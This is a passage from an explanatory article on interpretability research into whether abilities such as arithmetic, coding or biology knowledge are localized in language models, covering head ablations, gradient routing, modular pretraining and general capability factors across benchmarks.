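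For example, suppose an intact model scores 80. It scores 50 without heads 1, 2 and 3, 50 without heads 3, 4 and 5, and 80 without heads 1, 4 and 6. Head 3 may cause both drops, or heads 2 and 5 may cause one each. The first explanation requires one 30-point effect and the second requires two, so the penalty favours the first.

Removing the five heads with the largest estimated effects lowered Llama's score on GSM8K by 40.6 points, from 78.5%. The average over four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the score on a test of plain sums by 60.2 points, so their effect was not limited to one benchmark.

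Bair and colleagues repeated the experiment on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GSM8K scores fell by 22.8 to 60.5 points. The Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters lost 69%, 62% and 52% of their original scores, while the Qwen models show no clear trend. These mathematics results don't support the researchers' conclusion that larger models concentrate their abilities in fewer heads, and the Llama trend is the opposite of what we would expect if it were true.

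The evidence that these heads are selective is good but incomplete. The four general benchmarks test common sense, reading and knowledge, and mostly don't require exact calculation. The detailed results don't include programming scores for the models without their math heads, or GSM8K scores for the models without their coding heads, so they don't show a double dissociation between mathematics and programming.

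The method could also easily miss heads that can replace one another. If either of two heads can support an ability, only removing both harms it. With 100 runs and 2% of the heads removed in each, the chance that any run removes a particular pair together is only about 1 in 25. So if the search finds no important heads for an ability, the ability may be spread over many heads, or it may depend on a few interchangeable ones.

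The math heads are not sufficient for mathematics. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads they had identified and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. They describe this result as preliminary and give no scores.

### What the math heads do

Two of the heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, account for most of the effect. Removing only these two lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 35 points. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already identified what these heads do by tracing how Llama3-8B, a closely related model, answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

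Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on this prompt but replaced the output of one component with its output on a different sum, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed a lot, the component mattered. Very few attention heads mattered. At the equals sign, the head in layer 16 attends to the first number, the head in layer 15 attends to the second, and a head in layer 2 attends to the operator. Each head copies that information to the position of the equals sign.

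The MLPs in the second half of the network then compute the answer there, using many rough rules instead of a single procedure for subtraction. For example, one neuron is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to a number's last digit or to its remainder after division. The correct answer, 158, satisfies more of the active rules than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 200 neurons in each of these MLPs to reproduce the model's answers, and nearly half of the important neurons differed from one operation to another.

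They also found that all the MLPs and a few heads were nearly sufficient for short arithmetic problems. To test this, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over many problems. Keeping six heads preserved about 97% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. Multiplication took 20 heads to reach 90%. This test disrupts the model less than setting outputs to zero, because the average still carries the information that the text is an arithmetic problem.

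So the two most important math heads pass the numbers to the MLPs, which do the arithmetic. If the wires between a calculator's keys and its adding circuit were broken, the calculator would get every sum wrong even though the circuit was intact. By the definitions above, those wires are necessary for addition and selective for it, but they do not contain the calculator's ability to add.

To solve GSM8K problems, a model must work out which sums to do as well as do them. One could test whether the heads help it choose the sums by removing the heads and giving the model a calculator, or by counting how many of its wrong solutions then contain the right equations. Bair and colleagues note the overlap with the earlier study but do not investigate such questions. In the smallest Llama model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the score on plain sums by only 2 points, so the heads in that model probably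 do something other than sums.

In another experiment, they replaced each of the five heads' outputs with its average instead of zero, which amounts to removing the heads and adding constant vectors, as steering does. The GSM8K score still fell by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 without the constants, and the difference is smaller than the variation between repetitions. We should expect this if the heads carry numbers, because a fixed vector can't supply 226 and 68 in one problem and 20 and 80 in the next.

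### Reasoning without reliable sums

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to separate what a model has memorised from how it reasons (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). They edited the weights instead of removing heads, and used the curvature of the loss to choose what to remove.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If a slight change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high, and the prediction depends heavily on the exact values of those weights. Memorised texts have very high curvature, but each in its own directions. Suppose that 1,000 texts all rely on one direction, with a curvature of 1 each, so that the average is also 1. If one of them is a memorised poem, it might also have a curvature of 100 in a direction that no other text uses, but the average over all the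 texts in that direction is only 0.1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore a good place to look for memorised text.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens. They split weight matrices in the MLPs of three layers of OLMo-2-7B into components and ranked the components by curvature. They kept the top-ranked components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. The table shows what share of its original score the model kept on several kinds of test.

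| Kind of test | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit damaged the model's arithmetic much more than its logic. On a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score hardly changed.

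Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises sums or uses narrow, specialised directions to calculate them. The second explanation fits well with the rough rules in Llama, since a neuron for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is useful for very few texts. Either way, "mathematical ability" covers at least two separable abilities, since the edited model can still work out what to calculate but often miscalculates.

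Arithmetic may simply be more fragile than logic, though. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so a useful control would be to damage the same layers at random until prediction worsens by the same amount. If this also harmed arithmetic but not logic, the original result would have little to do with curvature.

The edit also removes recitation and some calculation while leaving reasoning in place, but the same method can't do the reverse. Most texts depend on the components that remain, so deleting those to remove reasoning would probably damage nearly everything else.

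### Skills and answer formats

In *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, Li and Li (2026) propose a numerical measure of how selective a part is in models that answer questions about images. They studied four skills: counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances.

They disable the heads chosen for a skill and record how many correct answers become wrong. They then subtract the effect of disabling equally many random heads in the same range of layers, and call the result the adjusted effect. The separability of the chosen heads is

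(adjusted effect on the target skill) − (largest adjusted effect on any other skill)

If disabling the counting heads spoils 50% of the counting answers and 25% of the position answers, and disabling random heads spoils 5% of each, the adjusted effects are 45 and 20. If the other two skills are affected less than position, the separability is 45 − 20 = 25. A negative score means that the heads matter more for some other skill than for the intended one. Li and Li also use a second intervention, which replaces the heads' outputs with those from an altered image that has a different correct answer.

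Choosing the 20 most important heads for each skill, as earlier researchers had done, gave an average separability of −4.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Heads that matter most for one skill often matter even more for another. When Li and Li chose heads by comparing their importance across skills, the average rose to 28.4, and it was 32.6 and 20.0 in two other models of similar or smaller size. Separability still varied a lot between skills. Counting was the most separable skill in two of the three models, while disabling the position heads gave slightly negative scores in two.

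Tasks that combine skills were harder to separate. For questions about both distance and size, the heads for counting and position mattered slightly more than the heads for distance and size in all three models. If simple visual skills can overlap this much, we should not expect an ability as broad as reasoning to separate cleanly.

Much of what looks like a skill can also be an answer format. Li and Li asked the same questions in two formats, one requiring an answer such as "4 people" and the other a letter such as "B". Heads chosen with the first format had a separability of 40.1 when tested in that format, but only 6.7 when tested with letters. Choosing the heads with a mix of formats made the scores much more consistent.

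Bair and colleagues found that removing a single head from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from 60.4% to 23.7%, no better than guessing among four options. Its scores on word problems, programming and another set of science questions hardly changed. The head apparently helps the model answer knowledge questions in a particular multiple-choice format, and the knowledge itself is still there. When they removed the coding heads from Qwen2.5-14B, its score on a programming test fell from 36% to zero in every repetition, which might have a similar explanation.

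Whether a head looks selective also depends on which other abilities the researchers test. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) ranked the heads of two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, by their importance for 67 grammatical constructions. Related constructions often relied on similar heads, so a head for one construction could look selective next to an unrelated one but not next to a related one. For the math heads, the informative comparisons would be with closely related abilities, such as programming, solving logic puzzles and reading tables of figures.

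### Parts that nearly everything needs

If a network had a part for general intelligence, removing it should harm every demanding task. Bair and colleagues did find heads in the first two layers whose removal damages many tasks at once, which they call universal heads. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B after removing one head at a time. MBPP and HumanEval are both tests of Python programming.

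| | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 78.5 | 58.4 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Without head 29 in layer 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 23.2 | 66.3 |
| Without head 31 in layer 1 | 1.3 | 44.8 | 0 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| Without head 31 in layer 0 | 69.4 | 32.8 | 0 | 63.6 | 64.6 |

Removing the first of these heads seems to have left the model unable to produce a proper answer. On GSM8K it often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over. On MBPP it wrote the same function for every problem, one that checks whether a number is prime. On HumanEval it printed a string of backticks, the marks that enclose computer code. A model that can't produce an answer scores zero even if it could have reasoned its way to one, so these numbers don't show that the head is responsible for intelligence.

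The pattern of scores doesn't fit a loss of general intelligence either. Without head 31 in layer 1, the model solves almost no word problems but keeps its whole MMLU score. It also fails every problem in one Python test but keeps three-quarters of its score in the other. A model that had lost reasoning ability should still write fluent text and fail hard problems before easy ones.

One of the three heads, head 31 in layer 0, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps the model direct attention there when a head has nothing useful to attend to. Universal heads could also explain why the model that kept only its math heads failed. That model had probably lost its universal heads, so it would have failed even if the math heads did all the mathematics.

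Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight, called a super weight, to zero can ruin a large language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that the weights Yu's group identified are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B, however, removing the largest weights did no harm. These two models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest weights.

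A single weight is even smaller than the 26-byte update that raised Qwen's scores, so it can't contain much of an ability either. It can still be critical because later layers have adapted to the unusually large activations it helps produce. Gemma also had the highest accuracy of the models tested in the study, so a model evidently doesn't need a super weight among its largest weights to perform well.

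Universal heads and super weights are therefore necessary for many abilities, but they do not make a model good at any of them. To show that a part is responsible for general ability, researchers would have to find that improving or impairing it gradually changes performance on many different tasks while the model still writes coherent answers.

### Raising a score by removing heads

Removing attention heads sometimes improves a model's performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched three models with about 3 billion parameters for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises a score. They first removed each head individually and kept the ten whose removal raised the score most. They then tried every pair and trio of these ten, chose the best set and tested it on new problems.

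The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B went from 68.0% to 74.3% and Qwen2.5-3B from 89.5% to 90.9%. Gains on programming, reading and common-sense questions were between 1.3 and 5.2 points. Some of these gains, such as 8 more problems out of 500, are small enough to be due to chance, but all twelve reported results are positive.

Removing three heads adds no computation to a network, so SmolLM3's extra correct answers must come from machinery it already had, which the heads were interfering with. Nguyen and colleagues also ran SmolLM3 in a mode where it doesn't reason before answering, so 70.4% probably understates its capability. Their result is therefore another case of elicitation.

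Why would training leave a harmful head in place? Nguyen and colleagues show how this can happen when two tasks conflict. Suppose that U, V and W are each +1 or −1 at random. In task A, the network sees U and V, and the right answer is V. In task B, it sees U and W, and the right answer is 2U + W. The network's prediction is

w₀U + w₁V + w₂W

where the input that is missing from a task counts as zero. The average squared errors are

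- for task A, w₀² + (w₁ − 1)²
- for task B, (w₀ − 2)² + (w₂ − 1)²

Task A requires w₀ = 0 and task B requires w₀ = 2. Training on both equally gives w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the compromise w₀ = 1, with an error of 1 on each task. If one head supplies the whole U term and nothing else, removing that head sets w₀ to 0. The error on task A then falls to 0, but the error on task B rises to 4, so the total error rises from 2 to 4.

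Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the gains in real models. Their simple network must give U the same weight in both tasks, while a language model can often identify the task from the prompt and adjust. If the explanation is right, some other ability should suffer when SmolLM3 gets better at arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues report scores only for the task used to choose the heads, so their results don't test this.

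The model has three heads, and nothing assigns the inputs to them in advance. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input in a single head, and that each head is equally likely to get it. The chance that the head with U has neither V nor W is therefore 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In the remaining runs, removing that head also removes V, W or both. Whether the U term can be removed by itself therefore depends on the training run. The trained networks make almost identical predictions in every case, so this can't be determined from a network's behaviour.

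## How training affects whether abilities can be separated

Two training runs of the three-head network can produce the same predictions, but only one leaves a term that researchers can remove by itself. If larger networks behave the same way, separability depends partly on how a network was trained, and the question of whether mathematics can be separated from general reasoning may have no single answer.

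A small example makes this plausible. Here are two ways of computing the absolute value of x, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero:

k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1

The two versions give the same output for every x, but only the second lets us change the two halves of the function separately. To double the output for positive inputs only, we can set a = 2 in the second version, which leaves the output for negative inputs unchanged. In the first version, the only number we can change is k, and doubling it also doubles the output for negative inputs.

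Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the same function to explain what they call a unified representation, in which one mechanism encodes each regularity. They also show two networks, compared earlier in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), that draw the same picture of a skull. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing among variations. The other learned the picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changing a typical weight in the other network distorts the picture incoherently. These are tiny networks that each draw a single image, but they show that networks with identical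 outputs can be organised very differently inside.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied separability in *On the creation of narrow AI* using artificial tasks whose structure they knew exactly. The input is a string of zeros and ones. A few "control" bits indicate which of the remaining bits matter, and the answer is the parity of those bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise.

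Suppose control bit A selects three bits with values 1, 0, 1, and control bit B selects three with values 1, 1, 1. With only A on, the answer is the parity of A's three bits, which is 0 because there are two ones. With only B on, it is 1. With both on, the answer is the parity of all six bits, which is 1 because there are five ones. A network that can already compute the parities for A and B can get this answer more easily, because it only needs the parity of those two results, 0 and 1.

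The main experiment used four simple tasks of four bits each, plus a composite task that used all 16 bits. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks on all five tasks, 27 of 40 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When they trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 did.

The likely reason is that the first layer computes the four simple parities and the second layer combines them. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, though more slowly. But where a network does build one skill from others, the composite skill can be removed without the simple ones, but not the reverse. Removing the second layer's work would destroy only the composite skill, while removing the first layer's would destroy the simple skills as well.

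Michaud and colleagues warn that these tasks are contrived and that many real skills, such as driving a car, can be learned without first training on broad data like internet text.

### Same tasks, different seeds

They then trained networks on two families of tasks. Each family had three simple tasks and a composite of them, and the families used different input bits. The tasks don't require the two composites to share any machinery.

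They pruned the networks to keep the first composite and lose the second. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first composite, deleted the neurons that mattered least, and then briefly retrained the networks on the first composite. The retraining was too short for a network to learn the task from scratch, so if performance came back, some of the mechanism must have survived the pruning.

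The results depended on the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. In some networks, pruning as much as possible without losing the first composite also permanently removed the second. In others, the second partly recovered after a little retraining. Some neurons mattered for both families, although the families share no input bits.

Training rewards correct answers, and many arrangements of neurons give the same ones, so the arrangement a network ends up with can depend on chance. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might have separated the abilities in more of the networks. But the tasks were the same in every run, so the differences between runs must come from the networks.

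The team also tried to make skills more local, using a penalty called the group lasso. It adds up the length of each neuron's weight vector:

R = Σ √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

This penalty favours using fewer neurons. Spreading a total squared weight of 50 evenly over two neurons gives a penalty of 5 + 5 = 10, while putting it all in one gives √50, or about 7. After 10,000 further steps of training on the first composite with this penalty, the networks could lose more neurons, and the second composite did not recover at any level of pruning. However, this narrowed the networks rather than sorting their skills into separate places, because the extra training contained no examples of the second composite and the penalty could wear away whatever only that skill needed.

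The same study found little sign that a skill has its own separate place in a language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in predicting Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning and retraining worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to match a larger Llama's predictions (distillation). Pruning also worked better than distillation for a network that recognised handwritten even digits.

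But it hardly mattered which parts of Llama the team pruned. From one model, they removed the half of the MLP neurons and the fifth of the residual stream entries that seemed least important for Python. By the time retraining had brought its loss back to the original value of about 1.3, a model pruned at random to the same extent had reached 1.301. This suggests that Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons, but inaccurate importance scores might also explain the result. The scores were estimates, and for residual stream entries their correlation with the true effect of removal was only 0.05. The team tested the pruned models only on Python, so we don't know which other skills the models lost.

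### Gradient routing

Researchers can try to choose where in a network a skill develops instead of leaving the location to chance in ordinary training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of the network learn from which data. The whole network still makes each prediction, but for selected data, a mask stops the error signal from reaching the parts that are not supposed to learn from it.

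Suppose a network with two weights predicts (w₁ + w₂)x. Both weights start at zero, and a biology example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 4. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 4)², so its gradient with respect to each weight is 2(0 − 4) = −8. With a step size of 0.25, an ordinary update adds 2 to both weights. If we route biology to w₂, a mask sets the gradient of w₁ to zero, so only w₂ changes.

| | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | Prediction after deleting w₂ |
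|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ordinary update | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One routed update | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Many routed updates | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Both networks learn the answer, but deleting w₂ from the ordinary one removes only half of what it learned. The routed network learns more slowly because only one of its weights changes to fit the answer.

Routing can separate skills that would normally overlap. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and redraw the images from it. Ordinarily, a code learned from the digits 0 to 4 also works well for 5 to 9. They routed the low digits to one half of the code and the high digits to the other, and added a penalty on large values in the code. A decoder that received only the high-digit half could then redraw 5 to 9, but drew almost the same image for every low digit.

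Cloud and colleagues also built a steering vector into a language model with 303 million parameters. During training, they routed the prediction of the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. Adding a number to that entry afterwards made the model write about California. The tokens most closely aligned with the entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. They call this absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it for related text, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the feature again.

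Their largest experiment separated abilities less cleanly. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology texts, but by about 1.9 on general educational text. The intended difference appeared only after they trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it and then retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The chosen neurons therefore held some virology knowledge, along with much that the model needed for other text.

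### Taking biology out of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellows programme. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Three rules governed training:

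- Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved parameters were set to zero, so the rest of the network had to manage without them.
- All remaining articles trained the whole network in the usual way.

After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. They compared the resulting model with two models trained without certain articles and expressed each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less training.

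| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Trained without biology | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Trained without biology or the related subjects | about 95% | 67% | −15% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models were trained on other topics in the time saved. Gradient masking removed the most knowledge of biology, partly because it also caught biology in articles with other labels, but it considerably reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects too.

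The biology knowledge was also hard to restore. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on data that was half biology until it matched an ordinary model. This took 350 steps for the model trained with gradient masking, and 325 and 350 steps for the two models trained on filtered data. A model that had learned biology normally and then been put through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50 steps, which suggests that the procedure had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

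However, the masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. This seriously weakens the result as evidence of separability, because an ability is easy to remove cleanly if the network barely acquired it. In a looser variant, training on biology could also update the token vectors and part of each MLP. Its penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. Sharing parameters seems to have helped the model learn biology, but this variant also reserved four times as many neurons, which may explain some of the improvement.

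### Modules that switch on and off

The newest version mostly avoids this weakness. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each MLP for every specialised subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where E₁ is a large core that is always on, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the core only some of the time. In their main experiment, this probability was one half.

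The measure of success is a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.5 means it does as well as that model did halfway through its training. In a test on children's stories, the ratio was 0.95 for topics whose module was on and 0.94 for the core topics. For stories about deadlines, one topic whose module was off, it was 0.61. A model that had never seen such stories still scored 0.65, because predicting them mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

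In a model with 800 million parameters, the method separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp about as well as training a separate model for each combination would have. It also tolerated missing labels better than filtering did. When half of the data had no label, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained with filtering, which had learned the subjects from the unlabelled half.

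The separation held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though each of the two largest sizes had only one training run. After a subject was removed, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject, but Roland and colleagues note that they still did better on it than smaller models. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

Other researchers have isolated narrower knowledge and behaviours. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives each source its own set of removable neurons, and switching these off largely erases facts that appeared only in that source. *LACUNA* (2026) plants personal details in known parameters to test whether unlearning methods can find them. Cloud and colleagues also separated two behaviours in a simple grid game, moving to a diamond and moving to a ghost. So far, these methods have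 isolated bodies of knowledge and narrow skills.

### Why nobody can label "general reasoning"

All of these methods require someone to decide which data should train which part of the network. This is fairly easy for biology, which has its own articles and vocabulary, but harder for reasoning, which has neither. Recipes, court judgments and detective stories all require inferences, as do most articles on biology.

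If we used selective gradient masking and labelled logic puzzles as reasoning, the reserved parameters would learn the puzzles. But a random tenth of the other text trains the rest of the network with those parameters switched off. Predicting that text well also takes inference, so the rest of the network would learn to reason too. If we instead labelled everything that needs inference, nearly all the data would go to the reserved part, which would then effectively be the whole model. Absorption might draw some general reasoning towards the puzzles, as it drew Oregon towards California, but training the rest of the network with the reserved parameters switched off works directly against this.

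The difficulty is also conceptual. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that people can draw on anything they know when forming beliefs. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," Fodor wrote. If so, general thinking can't be recognised by its subject matter, because it has none of its own.

Routing works less well when categories are vague. *SpecDrop* (2026) used labels to send data to different branches of a network. This raised accuracy from 63% to 79% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in clear categories, but made no detectable difference on a large collection of web text and other documents, whose categories overlap. Cloud and colleagues list how to choose data for localising broad capabilities as an open problem.

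A fair test would probably have to start with artificial text. Researchers could write pairs of passages about invented people and places, with the same vocabulary and final sentence. In one passage the final sentence repeats a stated fact, and in the other it follows only by inference. Routing the final sentence of the second passage would then target inference instead of a topic. Before any deletion, the model should reason as well as an ordinary model with the same training, a standard the biology model would not have met. After deletion, it should fail at inference on unfamiliar subjects and in new formats but still write fluently and recall facts. The experiment would need many random seeds and a relearning test, and it should count correct answers, since most routing studies of language models measure only loss. Success would show separation for only one kind of inference, so researchers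 would have to repeat the experiment for planning, analogy and other skills to say much about general ability.

### Does ordinary training favour sharing?

The results so far also support a more sceptical reading. If researchers have to impose separation, and this makes the network learn worse, then sharing is presumably the better solution and ordinary training will tend to find it. The biology model fits this reading well, as does DEMix, an older method that gives each subject its own module but has no shared core. Roland and colleagues report that DEMix performs poorly when some subjects have little data, because each module has to relearn basic language from its own texts.

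Evidence from ordinary training is mixed. Bair and colleagues found specialised attention heads in models that were not trained to be modular, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models develop specialised parts much as brains do. But *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters that sends each token to a few of its 128 "experts", and concluded that most of the experts' apparent modularity disappears under causal tests. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) cautions that even in networks designed to have modules, the modules can respond to different classes of input without working independently of one another if they compete for use but all stay active during training.

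In the parity networks, though, training seems to favour neither sharing nor separation, since some seeds produced separable skills and others didn't, with no extra penalty either way. How much performance is lost through separation also depends on the method. Roland and colleagues' modules lost only a few per cent on the children's stories. They limited the loss by letting specialised text update the shared core some of the time, and by leaving in that core everything the subjects have in common, which would include general reasoning if a model has it.

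## General intelligence as a factor across models and as machinery within one

If a language model has general reasoning, Roland and colleagues' training method would leave it in the shared core. The main evidence that models have anything like it comes from their test scores. Models that do well in mathematics usually also do well in programming, reading and translation, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between strong and weak models. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and called the number general intelligence. But a number that describes differences between models need not correspond to anything inside any single model.

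### Computing a general factor

A general factor is the single statistical dimension that explains most of the differences in test scores across a population of people or models. Here are invented scores for four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 58 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 82 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 74 |

1. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. From each score, subtract the benchmark's average, then divide by its standard deviation. In mathematics the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 22.4, so model A gets −1.34.
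2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks by multiplying each model's two standardised scores and averaging the products. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, and programming and translation have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for programming and translation.

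The weighted sum gives the models general scores of −1.82, −1.28, 1.28 and 1.82, which have a variance of 2.47. The three standardised benchmarks each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the general score explains 2.47/3, or 82%, of the variation.

This is the first principal component. Højer and colleagues applied the same calculation to activations. Factor analysis is a similar method that also allows for influences specific to each test.

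### One dimension in language models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simple benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to weaker models.

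Ilić and Gignac (2023), who study human intelligence, found similar correlations in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and they ask in the subtitle whether the pattern indicates intelligence or achievement. A pupil may do well in every subject because she reasons well or because she has studied more, and a model may likewise do well across tests because it was trained on more text.

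The number of factors isn't settled. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ruan and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

The most extensive recent work is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

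Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares the components of real benchmark scores with those of random tables of the same shape, because even random numbers produce components. The first component, which is the general dimension, was large; the second was on the borderline of statistical significance, and the rest were consistent with noise. Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, but poor at vision and mathematics for their general level. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

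### Differences between models and processes within one

In the invented example, the general factor is the list (0.61, 0.56, 0.56), with one entry for each benchmark. A steering vector has thousands of entries, one for each number in the residual stream. Nothing in the calculation connects the two, so it doesn't give us a steering vector. We also can't compute the factor for a single model, because the calculation needs differences between models and a table with one row has none.

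Separate mechanisms can produce a general factor if something outside them improves them all. Rich towns tend to have better roads, schools and swimming pools, so the quality of all three is correlated across towns. But a town's school and swimming pool share no parts, and closing one would leave the other open.

In language models, size and the amount of training could explain why scores on different tests rise together. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training (R² above 0.9). Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but in each of them more compute goes with better scores on nearly everything.

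The spread of models in the sample also affects the size of the correlations. Suppose that a model's mathematics score is t + e₁ and its programming score is t + e₂, where t depends on compute and e₁ and e₂ are independent, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is

variance of t / (variance of t + 1)

In a sample that mixes old and new models, t might have a variance of 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among models from a single year, the variance might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2, even though the models' internals are the same in both calculations. Epoch AI gives a related caveat about its own correlations, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period look more correlated.

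Psychologists have had the same argument about people. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor that explains differences between people does not necessarily explain what happens inside any of them. To apply it to individuals, researchers need separate evidence that the same structure holds within each person, because it may not. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, models that are better at mathematics tend to be better at translation, but training one model further on mathematics alone could make its translation worse.

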